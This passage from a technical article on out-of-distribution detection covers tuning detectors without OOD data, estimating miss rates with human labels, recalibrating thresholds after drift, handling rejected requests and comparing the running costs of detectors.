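An operator has to choose a detector and its settings before seeing the OOD inputs it will face. One option is to make substitutes for OOD inputs from ID data. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) chooses which layer of a diffusion model to use by testing how well each separates ID images from rotated and flipped copies. Without any OOD images for tuning, its detector averaged an AUROC of 89.7% on 12 pairs of image sets, compared with 83.8% for EigenScore. However, rotation changes an image's appearance but not its content, so this test might favour a layer that responds to appearance.

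For a text assistant, an engineer can get more realistic stand-ins for out-of-distribution inputs by leaving some of the assistant's own intents out of training. For example, the engineer trains the classifier without five of the banking intents and measures how many of the questions belonging to those intents each detector flags. Repeating this with different intents reduces the risk of choosing a detector that suits only one group.

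Once the service is running, people can label real inputs. If they review only the rejected ones, they can count false alarms but not misses. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) therefore has people label every rejected input and a random sample of the accepted ones. If the sample contains one accepted input in five, each miss found there counts as five. In the service with 2% OOD, reviewers would find all 130 caught requests and about 14 of the 70 missed ones. Counting those 14 as 70 gives the correct estimate of the miss rate, 70/200 or 35%.

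That takes about 2,500 labels for 10,000 requests. Sampling only 2% of the accepted requests would reduce this to about 800 labels, but because OOD inputs are rare, it would find only one or two misses on average, too few for a useful estimate.

Yamada and colleagues use the labels to adjust both the threshold and the score. Their system rejects everything until it has enough labelled OOD inputs to give statistical confidence that it will accept fewer than 5% of OOD inputs, then lowers the threshold. In tests where 20% of inputs were OOD and their source did not change, it stayed within that limit and eventually accepted far more ID images than a fixed energy score with an adjustable threshold. When the source changed to images that were harder to detect, the share of OOD images accepted temporarily rose above the limit. In one such test it rose further than with a fixed score, because the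 learned score had become specialised to the earlier OOD images.

### Recalibrating after a change

Changing the encoder changes the scale of the scores, so the old threshold no longer corresponds to 5% false alarms. Even adding examples to a k-NN bank can make the old threshold more lenient, because the distance to the k-th neighbour can only shrink. After any such change, the engineer has to score the held-out ID inputs again.

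If the detector has learned from labelled OOD inputs, reusing those inputs to estimate how many it misses makes it look better than it is. Yamada and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of their method that uses only labels collected after the latest change to the score. Their experiments used a simpler version that keeps the older labels.

When the ID inputs drift, the operator needs a new held-out set from recent traffic that includes legitimate inputs the detector rejected. If the operator uses only accepted inputs, each new threshold cuts off the lowest-scoring 5% of the inputs that the previous one accepted. After ten thresholds set this way, the detector would accept only about 60% of legitimate inputs.

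A rising rejection rate is a reason to check the calibration, but it can mean either that OOD inputs have become more common or that legitimate inputs have changed. The operator can tell which only by reading some of the rejected inputs.

### What to do with a rejected request

If the service with 2% OOD requests declines every request its detector flags, it turns away 490 legitimate requests to stop 130 OOD ones. Asking a clarifying question is often less disruptive. For example, an assistant unsure about "what is the balance on my bills" can ask whether the customer means the account balance.

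The response can also depend on the p-value. The service might decline requests with a p-value of at most 0.005 and ask about those between 0.005 and 0.05. On average, it would then decline at most 49 of the 9,800 legitimate requests outright.

Sending rejected requests to a person costs more but also produces the labels needed for recalibration. Sending them to a larger model is faster, but the model also makes mistakes. In the deployed assistant described earlier, only about half of the messages that the larger model labelled out of scope actually were. None of these responses helps with the 70 OOD requests that the detector accepts.

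### Running costs

Logit, distance and retrieval scores usually add little to the model's running time. In Li and colleagues' test, the language model took 9.6 milliseconds per message. Maximum softmax probability added 0.6% to that time, cosine similarity 1.4%, the linear gate 1.5% and Mahalanobis distance 3.6%.

For images, a detector's relative running time depends on the size of the network. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) compared the running times of several detectors with that of the energy score on four tasks. k-NN distance took 21% to 26% longer on the two tasks where the energy score needed 0.9 milliseconds per input, but 4% to 6% longer on the two slower tasks. Mahalanobis distance took 3% to 5% longer on three tasks and 40% longer on the fourth. ViM's time stayed within 4% of the energy score's on all four.

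Running time also depends on the implementation. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that Mahalanobis distance added 18% to the running time of a ResNet-50 but more than doubled that of a ViT-B/16, using code that the paper calls naive. *XOOD* (2022) measured a more than tenfold increase using a modified version of the code for the 2018 Mahalanobis method, perhaps because that method also alters each image and combines several layers.

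Detectors that run a diffusion model on the pixels need far more computing time. Javid and colleagues measured between 0.15 and 191 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, with 0.28 seconds for their own method and 9.5 for EigenScore. At those speeds, processing 10,000 images one at a time would take between 25 minutes and 22 days. These measurements do not cover the small diffusion models that estimate the density of embeddings.

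For most services, human review will cost more than computing. On ImageNet, k-NN search with the full bank added 3.5 milliseconds per image, or 35 seconds for 10,000 requests. Reviewing the 620 rejected requests at one minute each would take more than ten hours.
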